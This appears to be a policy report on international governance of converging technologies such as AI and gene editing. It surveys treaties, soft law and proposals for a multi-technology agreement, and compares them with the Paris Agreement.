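# International Oversight of Converging Technologies, Compared with the Paris Agreement

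## What converging technologies are and what an international agreement can do

Converging technologies are technologies from separate fields, such as artificial intelligence (AI) and gene editing, that people combine in the same products or methods, or whose risks are linked. International rules mostly deal with these fields one at a time, so several authors have proposed a multi-technology agreement, under which one set of international institutions would oversee several such technologies. Commentators often name the Paris Agreement of 2015 as a model for governing AI. Under that agreement, each member state sets its own climate target, renews it every five years and joins the others in reviewing their collective progress. Whether states could oversee AI, gene editing and similar technologies together is a separate question from whether Paris is a suitable model, since technologies could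 need joint oversight and still be poorly suited to self-chosen national targets.

### The technologies

The idea of convergence is older than the current wave of AI. Writing for the US National Science Foundation in the early 2000s, Roco and Bainbridge used the term for the "synergistic combination" of four fields (nano-bio-info-cogno): nanotechnology, which engineers matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, biotechnology, information technology, and technologies based on cognitive science. They expected large gains in human abilities and productivity if people paid proper attention to ethics. Their definition is mostly a list of fields and leaves open what changes when the fields are combined.

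A later definition has three features. Sensors and computing power spread through both objects and living bodies; the boundaries between the physical, the digital and the biological blur; and technologies such as AI, gene editing and neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) are combined more often, on a large scale, in ways that people may find hard to detect or manage. This definition is closer to what worries governments. But it also makes difficulty of control part of the definition, so anyone who adopts it has partly assumed, before examining any case, that ordinary rules will fail. A definition based only on the combination of technologies leaves that question open.

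Gene editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. The best-known tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which scientists adapted for this purpose in 2012. It pairs a protein that cuts DNA with a short strand of RNA that guides the protein to a matching sequence. The cell often gains or loses a few letters of DNA when it repairs the cut, which can switch the gene off. Synthetic biologists go further, designing and building biological parts or whole organisms that may not exist in nature. The two fields overlap, because a gene editor can itself be a designed protein.

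The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, gives a working definition of frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. "General-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. The report adds that people use "frontier AI" for systems that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. The reference to today's systems is awkward for a treaty, because a system at the frontier when states sign may be quite ordinary by the time they ratify.

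Researchers already combine AI and biology in harmless and useful ways. In April 2024 the company Profluent Bio announced OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor developed with AI models trained on the genomes of microbes and viruses. According to the law article *The recognition pathway*, its protein differs from the standard Cas9 at 403 positions. In *AI-designed OpenCRISPR-1 enables efficient targeted mutagenesis and prime editing in rice*, Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) used the editor on three rice genes that the bacterium behind bacterial blight uses to obtain the plant's sugar. When they targeted all three genes at once, 85% of the plants had edits in all three, compared with 100% with standard Cas9. Plants with all three genes disabled resisted all three bacterial strains tested.

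*CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* describes CRISPR-GPT, software for planning gene-editing experiments. The software is built on large language models and works as an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. It helps a scientist choose among CRISPR systems, design the guide RNA, draft the laboratory protocol and analyse the data. Its developers used it to switch off four genes in human lung cancer cells and to activate two in melanoma cells.

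CRISPR-GPT draws on the general reasoning of language models, while Profluent relied on specialised models of biological sequences. An agreement limited to frontier AI could cover the models underneath CRISPR-GPT but not the ones Profluent used to produce the gene editor.

### Three meanings of convergence

Writers on convergence often conflate three claims: that technologies are combined in one product, that one technology speeds up another, and that unrelated technologies pose the same governance problem. Each claim supports a different kind of agreement.

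Some converging technologies are products. A digital pill joins a drug to a sensor that records whether the patient has taken it, and a brain implant may depend on AI to decode the signals it picks up. Regulators can inspect such products, but an agency that knows how to test a drug for toxicity may not know how to test its sensor for security flaws. States could address much of this gap in expertise by agreeing on common product standards and on which authority tests for what. They probably don't need a new world body to do this.

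Sana Zakaria and Timothy Marler argue in RAND's *Nations Must Collaborate on AI and Biotech—or Be Left Behind* (2023) that machine learning is speeding up gene editing, and that new sectors can arise where technologies meet, often before any policy exists for them. *Beyond GMOs*, a review of gene-edited crops, describes AI models that help design guide RNA, predict unintended cuts and forecast which changes an edit will leave behind. In October, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced an open-source model that outperforms earlier ones on difficult design problems.

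The finished product may contain no trace of AI. In all but one of the edited rice lines they examined, Gupta and colleagues found offspring that kept the edit but had lost the inserted genes for the editing machinery. The AI-designed editor also left nearly the same pattern of mutations as the natural one. An inspector probably couldn't tell from one of those seeds that AI had been involved, and a product standard wouldn't catch it. Oversight of acceleration therefore has to apply earlier, to the AI model or the laboratory, or else require the bodies responsible for AI and for biology to share what they know. Either way, it needs to cover only the fields that actually advance one another.

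Some technologies raise similar political problems but have no practical connection. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) treats nuclear power and synthetic biology together, though nobody combines them in one device. With both, states must cooperate while they are unsure of the benefits and risks, and while some of them have far greater technical capacity than others. These shared problems are a reason for common procedures for weighing evidence, reporting and revising rules, but not for common limits, since a safety limit for a reactor would be useless in a gene laboratory.

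The case for a multi-technology agreement depends largely on distinguishing these claims. The evidence that AI speeds up biology is strong, but by itself it supports only a link between AI oversight and biological oversight. Advocates of including nanotechnology and neurotechnology in the same agreement have to show either that these fields also contribute to the others or that shared procedures would be worth having anyway.

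### Treaties, protocols and soft law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. An "agreement", a "convention" and a "protocol" can therefore be equally binding.

A government usually joins a large treaty in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it wants to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, which commits it to the treaty. The interval gives the government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of ratifications. A state that ratifies can still exclude or alter particular provisions for itself by attaching a reservation, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the one proposed is incompatible with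 the treaty's purpose.

A treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it. The one exception is that a treaty rule can bind such states once it is recognized as customary international law, but nobody designing oversight for a fast-moving technology could count on that happening in time. The parties to an oversight treaty are states, so a duty will normally bind a company, such as an AI developer or a gene-editing firm, only when a government writes it into domestic law.

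States that agree on an aim but not yet on who must do what can start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol adds specific duties for the states that join it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the example of the ozone layer. States concluded a general convention to protect it in 1985 and followed it in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol on the substances that destroy ozone. According to the guide, such protocols make treaty-making simpler and faster.

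One convention could cover several technologies by setting shared procedures, with a protocol for AI, another for gene editing, and others added as needed. The drawback is that a state can join the convention and attend its meetings but decline the one protocol that would have constrained it.

States or companies can instead accept soft law, which consists of standards, declarations and guidelines that carry no legal obligation. States often call a text a "declaration" because they do not intend it to bind them, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Such texts can still gain legal force. The United Nations guide cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which was not intended to be binding but whose provisions may have reflected customary law or become part of it later.

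Another advantage of soft law over treaties is that companies can take part directly. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable AI models, according to Bengio and colleagues. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, so a company can generally loosen its own, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

### Dual use and the pacing problem

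Two features of these technologies make all of the legal tools harder to use. One is dual use, which means that the same technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. (Export officials use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military applications.) Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, but the companies had to decide what to do based on that evidence, and the same biological knowledge was useful to ordinary researchers.

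Because these technologies are dual-use, the simplest treaty, a ban on an entire technology, would sacrifice large benefits. States that banned gene editing, for example, would give up blight-resistant rice along with anything dangerous. An agreement therefore has to separate permitted from forbidden uses or trusted from untrusted users, or set a capability level above which stricter rules apply. All of these are harder to write and to verify than a ban. Export controls traditionally rely on lists of sensitive items, which work tolerably for equipment that has to pass through customs but much less well for a model or method that can cross a border as a file.

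The other feature is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Researchers published heritable edits in rice made with OpenCRISPR-1 about two years after its announcement. States adopted the convention on the law of treaties in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that convention codified a whole body of law, and the Montreal Protocol shows that states can follow up a framework convention in under three years when they want to. But AI is changing faster than gene editing. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that, over the previous year, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour. Those tasks have become much longer since.

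Amending a treaty is a slow way to keep it up to date. Under the default rules of the United Nations convention, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the old and new versions can be in force at the same time for different parties. States that want a quicker procedure have to write it into the treaty in advance.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act before the evidence is clear, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. *A theory of international technology regulation* questions whether there is ever a good time to act. While a technology is new, uncertainty and unequal capacities keep states from agreeing on robust rules. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then investments, habits and existing rules have formed around the technology, and states have less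 ability and less reason to depart from them. The rules become firmer over the years but change little in substance.

The article illustrates this with two cases, nuclear power and synthetic biology, so its claim is better read as a warning than as a general law. If the claim is even roughly right, it complicates a popular remedy for the pacing problem, which is to start with loose soft law and tighten it as knowledge improves. The wording that states choose early on, when they know least, may later bind them.

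## What existing international rules cover and where they stop

States have many international rules for biology and several for AI, but hardly any for the two combined. *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (Patrick and Barton, 2024) found no integrated global framework for bioengineering, only a regime complex, which is a set of overlapping agreements and bodies with no single authority above them. International rules for AI are similarly fragmented, but they are newer, and the largest powers have joined different agreements. Nanotechnology has no treaty of its own.

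### Weapons and modified organisms

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and nearly every state is now a party. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful purpose. The ban depends on purpose and mentions no technique, so it still covers new methods, such as a government's use of AI to help design a virus as a weapon.

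Because the ban depends on purpose, it also leaves a large gap. Some researchers give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to prepare for future pandemics. That purpose is peaceful, so a government that accidentally lets such a virus escape has not broken the ban. Patrick and Barton note that hundreds of incidents occur in US laboratories every year. They also want stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, since a digital design for a pathogen does little harm until someone makes the molecule. The weapons convention also lacks a verification system, and the US government believes that Russia and North Korea run secret programmes in breach of it.

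The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000 under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living modified organisms that cross borders. The importing country must give informed consent, based on a risk assessment, before an exporter first ships such an organism for release into the environment. The United States belongs to neither agreement. Canada and Argentina, which both grow modified crops on a large scale, are not parties to the protocol.

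Gene editing has made the protocol harder to apply. A living modified organism must have a "novel combination of genetic material", and governments disagree about whether a plant with a few missing letters of DNA and no foreign genes has one. Offspring of the rice that Gupta and colleagues edited with an AI-designed protein could therefore count as a modified organism in one country and as ordinary rice in another.

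The biodiversity convention's parties have begun to discuss convergence. An expert group that scanned synthetic biology for them identified the integration of AI and machine learning as one of the trends to assess. At their 2024 meeting in Cali, the parties started work on an action plan to help countries build skills in synthetic biology and gain access to the technology. This work consists of study and training and imposes no new duties. It also wouldn't cover human embryos, because the parties agreed in 1995 that human genetic resources lie outside the convention.

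### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. The main treaty on it is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Article 13 of the convention lets doctors alter a person's genome to prevent, diagnose or treat illness, but not with the aim of changing the genome of any descendant. The article predates the use of CRISPR for gene editing by fifteen years, but it still covers CRISPR because it refers to the aim of a procedure rather than the tool used.

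Its weakness is its limited membership. Marchant (2021), in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, counted 29 ratifications, all by European states, six of which had reservations about some provisions. He found no interest in joining outside Europe.

Other countries rely on national law, some of which is flimsy. In the United States, a clause in a spending law bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering heritable editing, but the clause lapses unless Congress renews it every year. No country had approved the procedure when Marchant wrote. Governments agreed that it was too early but disagreed about whether it could ever be acceptable, so he expected them to diverge if it proved safe and effective. A country may be permissive simply because its parliament has never legislated on the subject.

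A widely cited precedent is the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had edited human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. At least two of the children had already been born, and news of a third birth came later. His work went against clear international guidance. In 2015 the organisers of a summit in Washington, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to go ahead until researchers had shown the procedure to be safe and effective and society broadly agreed to it. The news of He's experiment broke as a second summit met in Hong Kong.

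China was not a party to the Oviedo Convention, so Article 13 did not apply. He Jiankui lost his job, and the Chinese authorities put him under house arrest, fined him and eventually sentenced him to three years in jail. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

Marchant argues that international governance can deter scientists from breaking agreed norms or ostracise those who do. Soft law did not deter He Jiankui, but it gave his peers a standard by which to condemn and ostracise him. One government punished him under its own law, which it could do because the scientist, the clinic and the parents were all within its jurisdiction.

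After He's announcement, the World Health Organization (WHO) appointed an expert committee, which published a governance framework and recommendations in July 2021. The committee proposed an international registry of genome-editing research, a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe experiments, and cooperation between governments on patients who travel for treatment. The reporting channel would address a failure from 2018, when some scientists abroad knew of He's plans but did not alert any authority. However, governments are not legally required to follow the framework.

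Other bodies have called for a moratorium. The International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, urged states to agree on one at least until researchers had proved the technique safe and effective. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two allied organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop treatments for living patients, so they have an interest in avoiding another scandal over embryos. States have not yet turned either call into a binding agreement.

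### Artificial intelligence and neurotechnology

The Council of Europe also produced the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations (Council of Europe, 2024). This definition covers both chatbots and models that predict where a gene editor will cut. Parties must manage the risks of AI systems, consider whether to ban particular uses, and report to one another within two years of joining and periodically after that.

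These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party declares how it will address the risks. It can apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend its declaration at any time. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, records that Norway chose to apply the principles, the European Union chose to apply them through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

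The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption could matter a great deal for the most dangerous models, because someone may steal a model, or its developer may lose control of it, before release.

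The treaty is also not in force. According to Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, joining a group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. Because the Union is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

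UNESCO has reached far more countries by asking less of them. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI has the backing of 193 countries, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). Governments apply it voluntarily, and companies receive only ethical guidance. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a similar recommendation on neurotechnology, which urges governments to protect mental privacy and the data that brain devices collect. Both recommendations cover brain implants that use AI, one of the few cases where existing standards overlap on a single converging product, but neither is binding.

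The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is unrelated to the Paris Agreement. Political leaders and company chiefs signed it on 9 November 2026, but the published copies differ slightly on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), an earlier version, lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not. Such differences would be a serious problem in a treaty, but this text is not legally binding.

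The signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, set up a public repository of non-sensitive test results, and share information about serious incidents better. Developers also promise to build mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This last promise covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe's treaty mostly exempts.

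Other promises are weaker. The sentence on independent evaluation contains the word "appropriate" twice, and the text sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth, which seems fair.

The Paris Call connects AI and biology, but it focuses on weapons rather than medicine. It gives particular attention to misuse in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It also concerns frontier models, so specialised biological models like Profluent's may well fall outside it.

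China has built an alternative with more members. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body based there (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to at least 34.

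The organisation's membership is clearer than its planned work. Its official aim is to promote cooperation on AI and make the technology beneficial, safe and fair. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, treats it as a bid to set the world's norms for AI. That may prove right, since engineers often follow technical standards more closely than declarations. But the RCC's list includes no limits on dangerous models. Support for open-source AI could even work against such limits, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it.

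None of these three recent AI instruments includes both the United States and China. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty but stayed out of the other two, while China has joined only the organisation it proposed. The two governments also hold talks with each other, and the United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence on AI but makes no rules.

| Instrument | Who is in it | What it asks | What it leaves out |
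|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly all states; binding | No biological agents without a peaceful purpose | Accidents in peaceful research; medical uses |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) and Cartagena Protocol (2000) | Most states, but not the US; binding | Consent of the importing country before the first release of a modified organism | Human genetics; unclear for some edited crops |
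| Oviedo Convention (1997) | 29 European states by 2021; binding | No procedure aimed at heritable changes to the human genome | Every country outside it |
| WHO framework on human genome editing (2021) | Advice to all governments; voluntary | A research registry, confidential reporting, cooperation on medical travel | Any penalty |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | 21 signatories, one ratification; not in force | Management of AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Defence, national security, most unreleased research |
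| Paris Call (2026) | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list; voluntary | Shared evaluations, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | Models below the frontier; the US and China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | At least 34 signatories | Cooperation on standards, access and open-source AI | Limits on models, judging by its listed functions |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI (2021) | 193 countries; voluntary | Ethical principles for national policy | Duties for companies |
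| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology (2025) | UNESCO's member states; voluntary | Protection of mental privacy and brain data | Duties for companies |

### A clinic, a model and patients in three countries

Suppose a clinic in a permissive country sells heritable embryo editing. To choose a guide RNA that will cause few unintended cuts, it uses an AI model built by a company in a second country. The patients fly in from a third country, where the procedure is illegal.

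The travel is the most realistic part. Marchant reports that patients already go abroad for stem cell treatments and for mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors combine the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. In 2016 a New York fertility team revealed that it had used the procedure to help a Jordanian couple have a child, transferring the embryo in Mexico. Marchant also warns of a race to the bottom, in which some governments keep their rules weak to attract foreign patients who pay well.

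Marchant points out that demand is likelier for new characteristics, such as resistance to a disease or some kind of enhancement, than for avoiding a genetic disease. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have a healthy child by testing embryos and implanting an unaffected one, so the clinic probably wouldn't get most of its business from them.

No binding international rule in the table stops the clinic. The weapons convention does not apply because the purpose is peaceful, and the biodiversity convention does not apply because the embryos are human. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention covers exactly what the clinic is doing, but the clinic's country has not joined. Somebody could report the clinic through the kind of channel the WHO's committee proposed, but the report would go to the one government with the power to close the clinic, and that government permits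 the business. He Jiankui went to jail because his government wanted to punish him, but no government with jurisdiction over the clinic wants to do the same.

The model's developer is even harder to regulate under these rules. If it signed the Paris Call and its model is at the frontier, it has promised to disclose the model's capabilities and known risks, but it could do so and still sell to the clinic. If the Council of Europe's AI treaty were in force and the developer's country were a party to it, the government would have to address the model's risks to human rights, but might or might not count helping to edit embryos among them. The developer may not even know why the clinic wants to predict where a gene editor will cut, since the same prediction is useful to a doctor treating sickle cell disease in an adult. The developer could set its model to refuse requests that involve human embryos,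 but nothing in the table requires this.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter because it binds companies directly. Its test for a foreign provider is whether anyone uses the system's output in the Union, and the clinic uses it elsewhere. Golpayegani and colleagues instead describe the Act as covering foreign providers whose systems affect EU citizens. On that reading, it might apply to the developer if the patients were, for example, French.

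The patients' home country forbids the procedure, but its law mainly governs what doctors do within its borders. Its government could make it a crime for residents to seek heritable editing abroad. It would then have to detect the edit in a child who may look like any other, and decide whether prosecuting the parents would help the child. If the edit went wrong, the family would need a remedy from the courts of the country where the clinic or the developer is based. The Paris Call's governments acknowledge the need for clear accountability when large-scale damage crosses borders, but an injury to one family falls far below that scale.

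None of these instruments specifically covers the combination of AI and embryo editing, but the case only partly supports a joint rule. If the clinic's country joined the Oviedo Convention and enforced Article 13, the clinic would have to stop, whether or not it used an AI model. A new multi-technology agreement would not close the clinic if the country declined to join. The larger gap here is in participation, and covering more technologies in a treaty does not bring in more countries.

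Joint oversight would make more difference in the developer's country. A health ministry there might learn of the clinic but have no authority over software, while the AI regulator that could act against the developer would have no reason to think about embryos. If the two had to share what they know, and developers had to check who was using a gene-editing model and for what, the clinic could lose access to that model even if its own government did nothing. The clinic could still choose its guide RNA by older methods, as He Jiankui did in 2018, or download an open-source model that no developer controls.

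## Proposals for one agreement covering several technologies

At least five published designs would put several technologies under common international oversight. Two are detailed enough to follow step by step. In the earlier one, states would agree on procedures first and write most of the rules later, while in the other, a body of experts would have the power to restrict dangerous research from the start.

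### A framework with few duties

Abbott (2011), in *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, concludes that regulating technologies directly at the international level is unrealistic, because the world has no legislature, no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, and no court whose rulings bind everyone. States could instead coordinate their national rules, and international bodies could "steer" them through persuasion, incentives and peer pressure.

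His proposed treaty is the Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation (FASTIR), an acronym he chose to suggest speed. It would cover nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology, applied cognitive science, synthetic biology, combinations of these, and innovations nobody has thought of yet.

Such a broad treaty can't contain many specific rules, and Abbott doesn't want it to. He thinks the main problem is that officials who face a new technology don't know what it will do, which values it will offend or who will oppose it. Each government also has a reason to regulate too lightly, because it wants its own companies to win. FASTIR would therefore start with duties to share information and consult. Its parties would report on new technologies from the earliest stage, involve scientists, workers and consumers in assessing them, warn one another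 of new rules that might affect trade, and help poorer countries take part. These duties would be legally binding, although Abbott would settle for a declaration if treaty talks failed.

Abbott takes most of these provisions from two environmental treaties, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the 1992 United Nations climate convention. (He dates the Vienna Convention to 1988, when it took effect, but states adopted it in 1985.) The climate convention is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, so FASTIR and Paris share a source. But Abbott was writing four years before Paris, and his design has no equivalent of its national targets.

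Abbott then looks for an organisation to run the agreement, one with the right members, experience in making the right kinds of rules, and compatible principles. UNESCO has over 190 members and has produced both treaties and declarations. But its work on science concentrates on culture and human rights, and the United States stayed out for nearly twenty years after leaving in the 1980s. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which then had 30 members, all industrialised states, has a large expert staff, some 200 specialised committees and formal channels for business and trade unions. Abbott thinks the OECD may be the better host, despite its emphasis on economic growth.

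That preference for the OECD is harder to defend now, because China is still not a member and has since founded an AI organisation of its own. Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, treated the OECD as a fallback because it had only 34 members, while the United Nations had 193. They found drawbacks in the other candidates too. The World Health Organization, for example, had produced only one treaty, on tobacco, and AI lay outside its remit. They suggested that a new body might be the best option. UNESCO has since become a stronger candidate, because its members have adopted recommendations on both AI and neurotechnology, but it still has little record of making binding rules for technology.

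FASTIR's members would meet as a Conference of the Parties (COP), advised by a scientific committee and supported by a secretariat that handles daily business. The COP would keep checking whether the rules still fitted the science. When a field needed firmer rules, the COP could adopt a protocol by vote, which Abbott expects to be quicker than negotiating a new treaty. A protocol might cover one field, such as synthetic biology, or an issue common to several, such as how to consult the public on ethical controversies. Each protocol would set its own conditions for taking effect.

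Because even a protocol takes time, Abbott adds two less formal ways to make rules. One relies on networks of national regulators, like the Basel Committee, in which central bankers and bank supervisors write guidelines on how much capital banks should hold. Many countries follow the guidelines, although they are not a treaty. The other relies on codes of conduct that companies and researchers write for themselves. His examples include the Responsible NanoCode of 2008, which an industry association drew up with the Royal Society and an investment firm. FASTIR would endorse codes that met agreed standards, in the hope that companies would compete to look responsible.

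The record of these methods is mixed. The financial crisis of 2008 showed that the Basel guidelines were badly deficient. Abbott blames their content rather than the network, and argues that their wide adoption shows how powerful such networks can be. But a powerful network can spread a bad rule as efficiently as a good one. He also cites the cooperation between American and European regulators that began in the mid-1990s. A business forum largely set its agenda while the matching labour forum nearly died out, and the Americans and Europeans reached only three agreements to recognise each other's product approvals. A network for AI or gene editing could easily have the same problems.

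FASTIR would do little about the embryo-editing clinic in the earlier example. Until states agreed on a protocol, no rule would forbid what the clinic does, although the networks might help health and AI regulators learn about it. Abbott might not want the clinic closed. He wants to prevent "risk havens", states that can produce or use risky innovations but lack the capacity to regulate them. But he also suggests that differences between national rules on a medical technology can be useful, because each society can keep the rules it prefers while people who disagree can go abroad.

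### A binding treaty against catastrophe

*Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (Wilson, 2013) proposes a much stronger but much narrower treaty. It would cover only technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Wilson borrows a rough threshold for a global catastrophe, under which an event that killed ten million people would qualify and one that killed ten thousand would not. The treaty would start with bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, and states could add others.

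At the time, Wilson saw only bioengineering as an immediate threat. In 2011 scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets. They wanted to prepare for a natural mutation, but the altered virus could have escaped, or someone could have copied the work. Wilson considered extending existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, but concluded that states would have to change them so radically that a new treaty would be better.

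Wilson's proposed treaty relies on a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society. He models this body on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces rules under laws passed by Congress. The experts would act when the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded an acceptable level. Every party would then have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until researchers knew more, and anyone who wanted to go ahead would have to rebut the experts' concern. Wilson's example of such a technology is a swarm of microscopic robots that search for oil underground.

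Research cannot establish the probability of some dangers. In those cases, the experts would identify steps to prevent the worst outcome, however unlikely, and states would have to take them if the cost was modest. Wilson suggests a fail-safe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. He also suggests barring scientists from synthesising certain highly lethal viruses until experts have shown that a vaccine could prevent deaths on a global scale.

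Under Wilson's proposal, states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. A similar vote could change the treaty for every party, including those that voted against the change, an idea he takes from the Montreal Protocol. Disputes would go to special science courts in each country or to an international court open to ordinary citizens. Wilson doubts that existing courts could handle such disputes, because US federal judges generally ask whether scientific evidence is testable and widely accepted, and nobody can test a global catastrophe.

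The treaty would also reach into laboratories:

- Facilities doing sufficiently dangerous research would register internationally, announce certain experiments in advance and open their records to inspectors.
- Laboratories with the most dangerous engineered pathogens would have to meet the highest biosafety standard, and states would limit the number of risky laboratories to what their regulators could oversee.
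- Manufacturers would fit DNA synthesisers with electronic locators and program them to refuse dangerous sequences.
- Scientists would complete safety training and belong to professional bodies that could punish them, much as bar associations punish lawyers.
- Before publication, a committee could require scientists to remove sensitive details from a paper.

Some of these measures suit biology much better than AI. An inspector can find a DNA synthesiser and check its locator. An AI developer could register its premises and install a firewall, as Wilson recommends for some laboratories, but neither would help much once someone had copied the model.

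*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) objects to this general way of thinking. It criticises scholars of existential risk for treating more and more things, including scientific research and the spread of knowledge, as threats to guard against, and warns that this may lead to surveillance of the whole planet. Wilson's rule on publication is milder, since scientists could still publish most of their findings. But his experts would decide what counted as dangerous, and their list would probably grow.

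The larger difficulty is getting states to agree. Wilson describes a discouraging precedent, the seven years of negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States withdrew from the talks in 2001, arguing that the protocol would be ineffective, harm research on biological defence and raise the biotechnology industry's costs, and the next administration also opposed it. Those talks covered one technology and a kind of weapon that most states had already renounced, whereas Wilson proposes inspections, bans and limits on publication for three technologies, at least two of which governments regard as sources of wealth and power.

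### How much precaution to require

Both designs include the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may, should or must act against a serious hazard before scientists are certain of it. Wilson cites a count of at least twenty definitions and sorts the versions found in treaties by what they oblige states to do.

The weakest version of the precautionary principle is in Article 3(3) of the 1992 climate convention. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing measures. This doesn't require any government to act, and the word "should" means that governments aren't even bound to stop using uncertainty as an excuse. Abbott proposes that FASTIR include "some form" of precaution and quotes this article as his example. He expects precaution to be perhaps the most controversial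 of FASTIR's principles. Wilson thinks the article is too weak for catastrophic risks. His criticism also applies to any agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement, because states concluded that agreement under the 1992 convention.

A second version allows countries an exception to their other duties. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a member may restrict imports when there is too little scientific evidence to assess a risk. Each country decides for itself, so levels of protection differ. These differences are tolerable for food standards, but Wilson points out that a global catastrophe could begin in the country that chose the least protection.

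He prefers a third version, which makes precaution a duty. His model is the treaty on trade in endangered species. When its parties are uncertain about a species' status or the effect of trade on it, they "shall" act in the best interest of conserving it. The treaty supports this duty with specific steps. For example, before parties can remove a species on the most protected list from protection, they must move it to a less strict list and monitor it.

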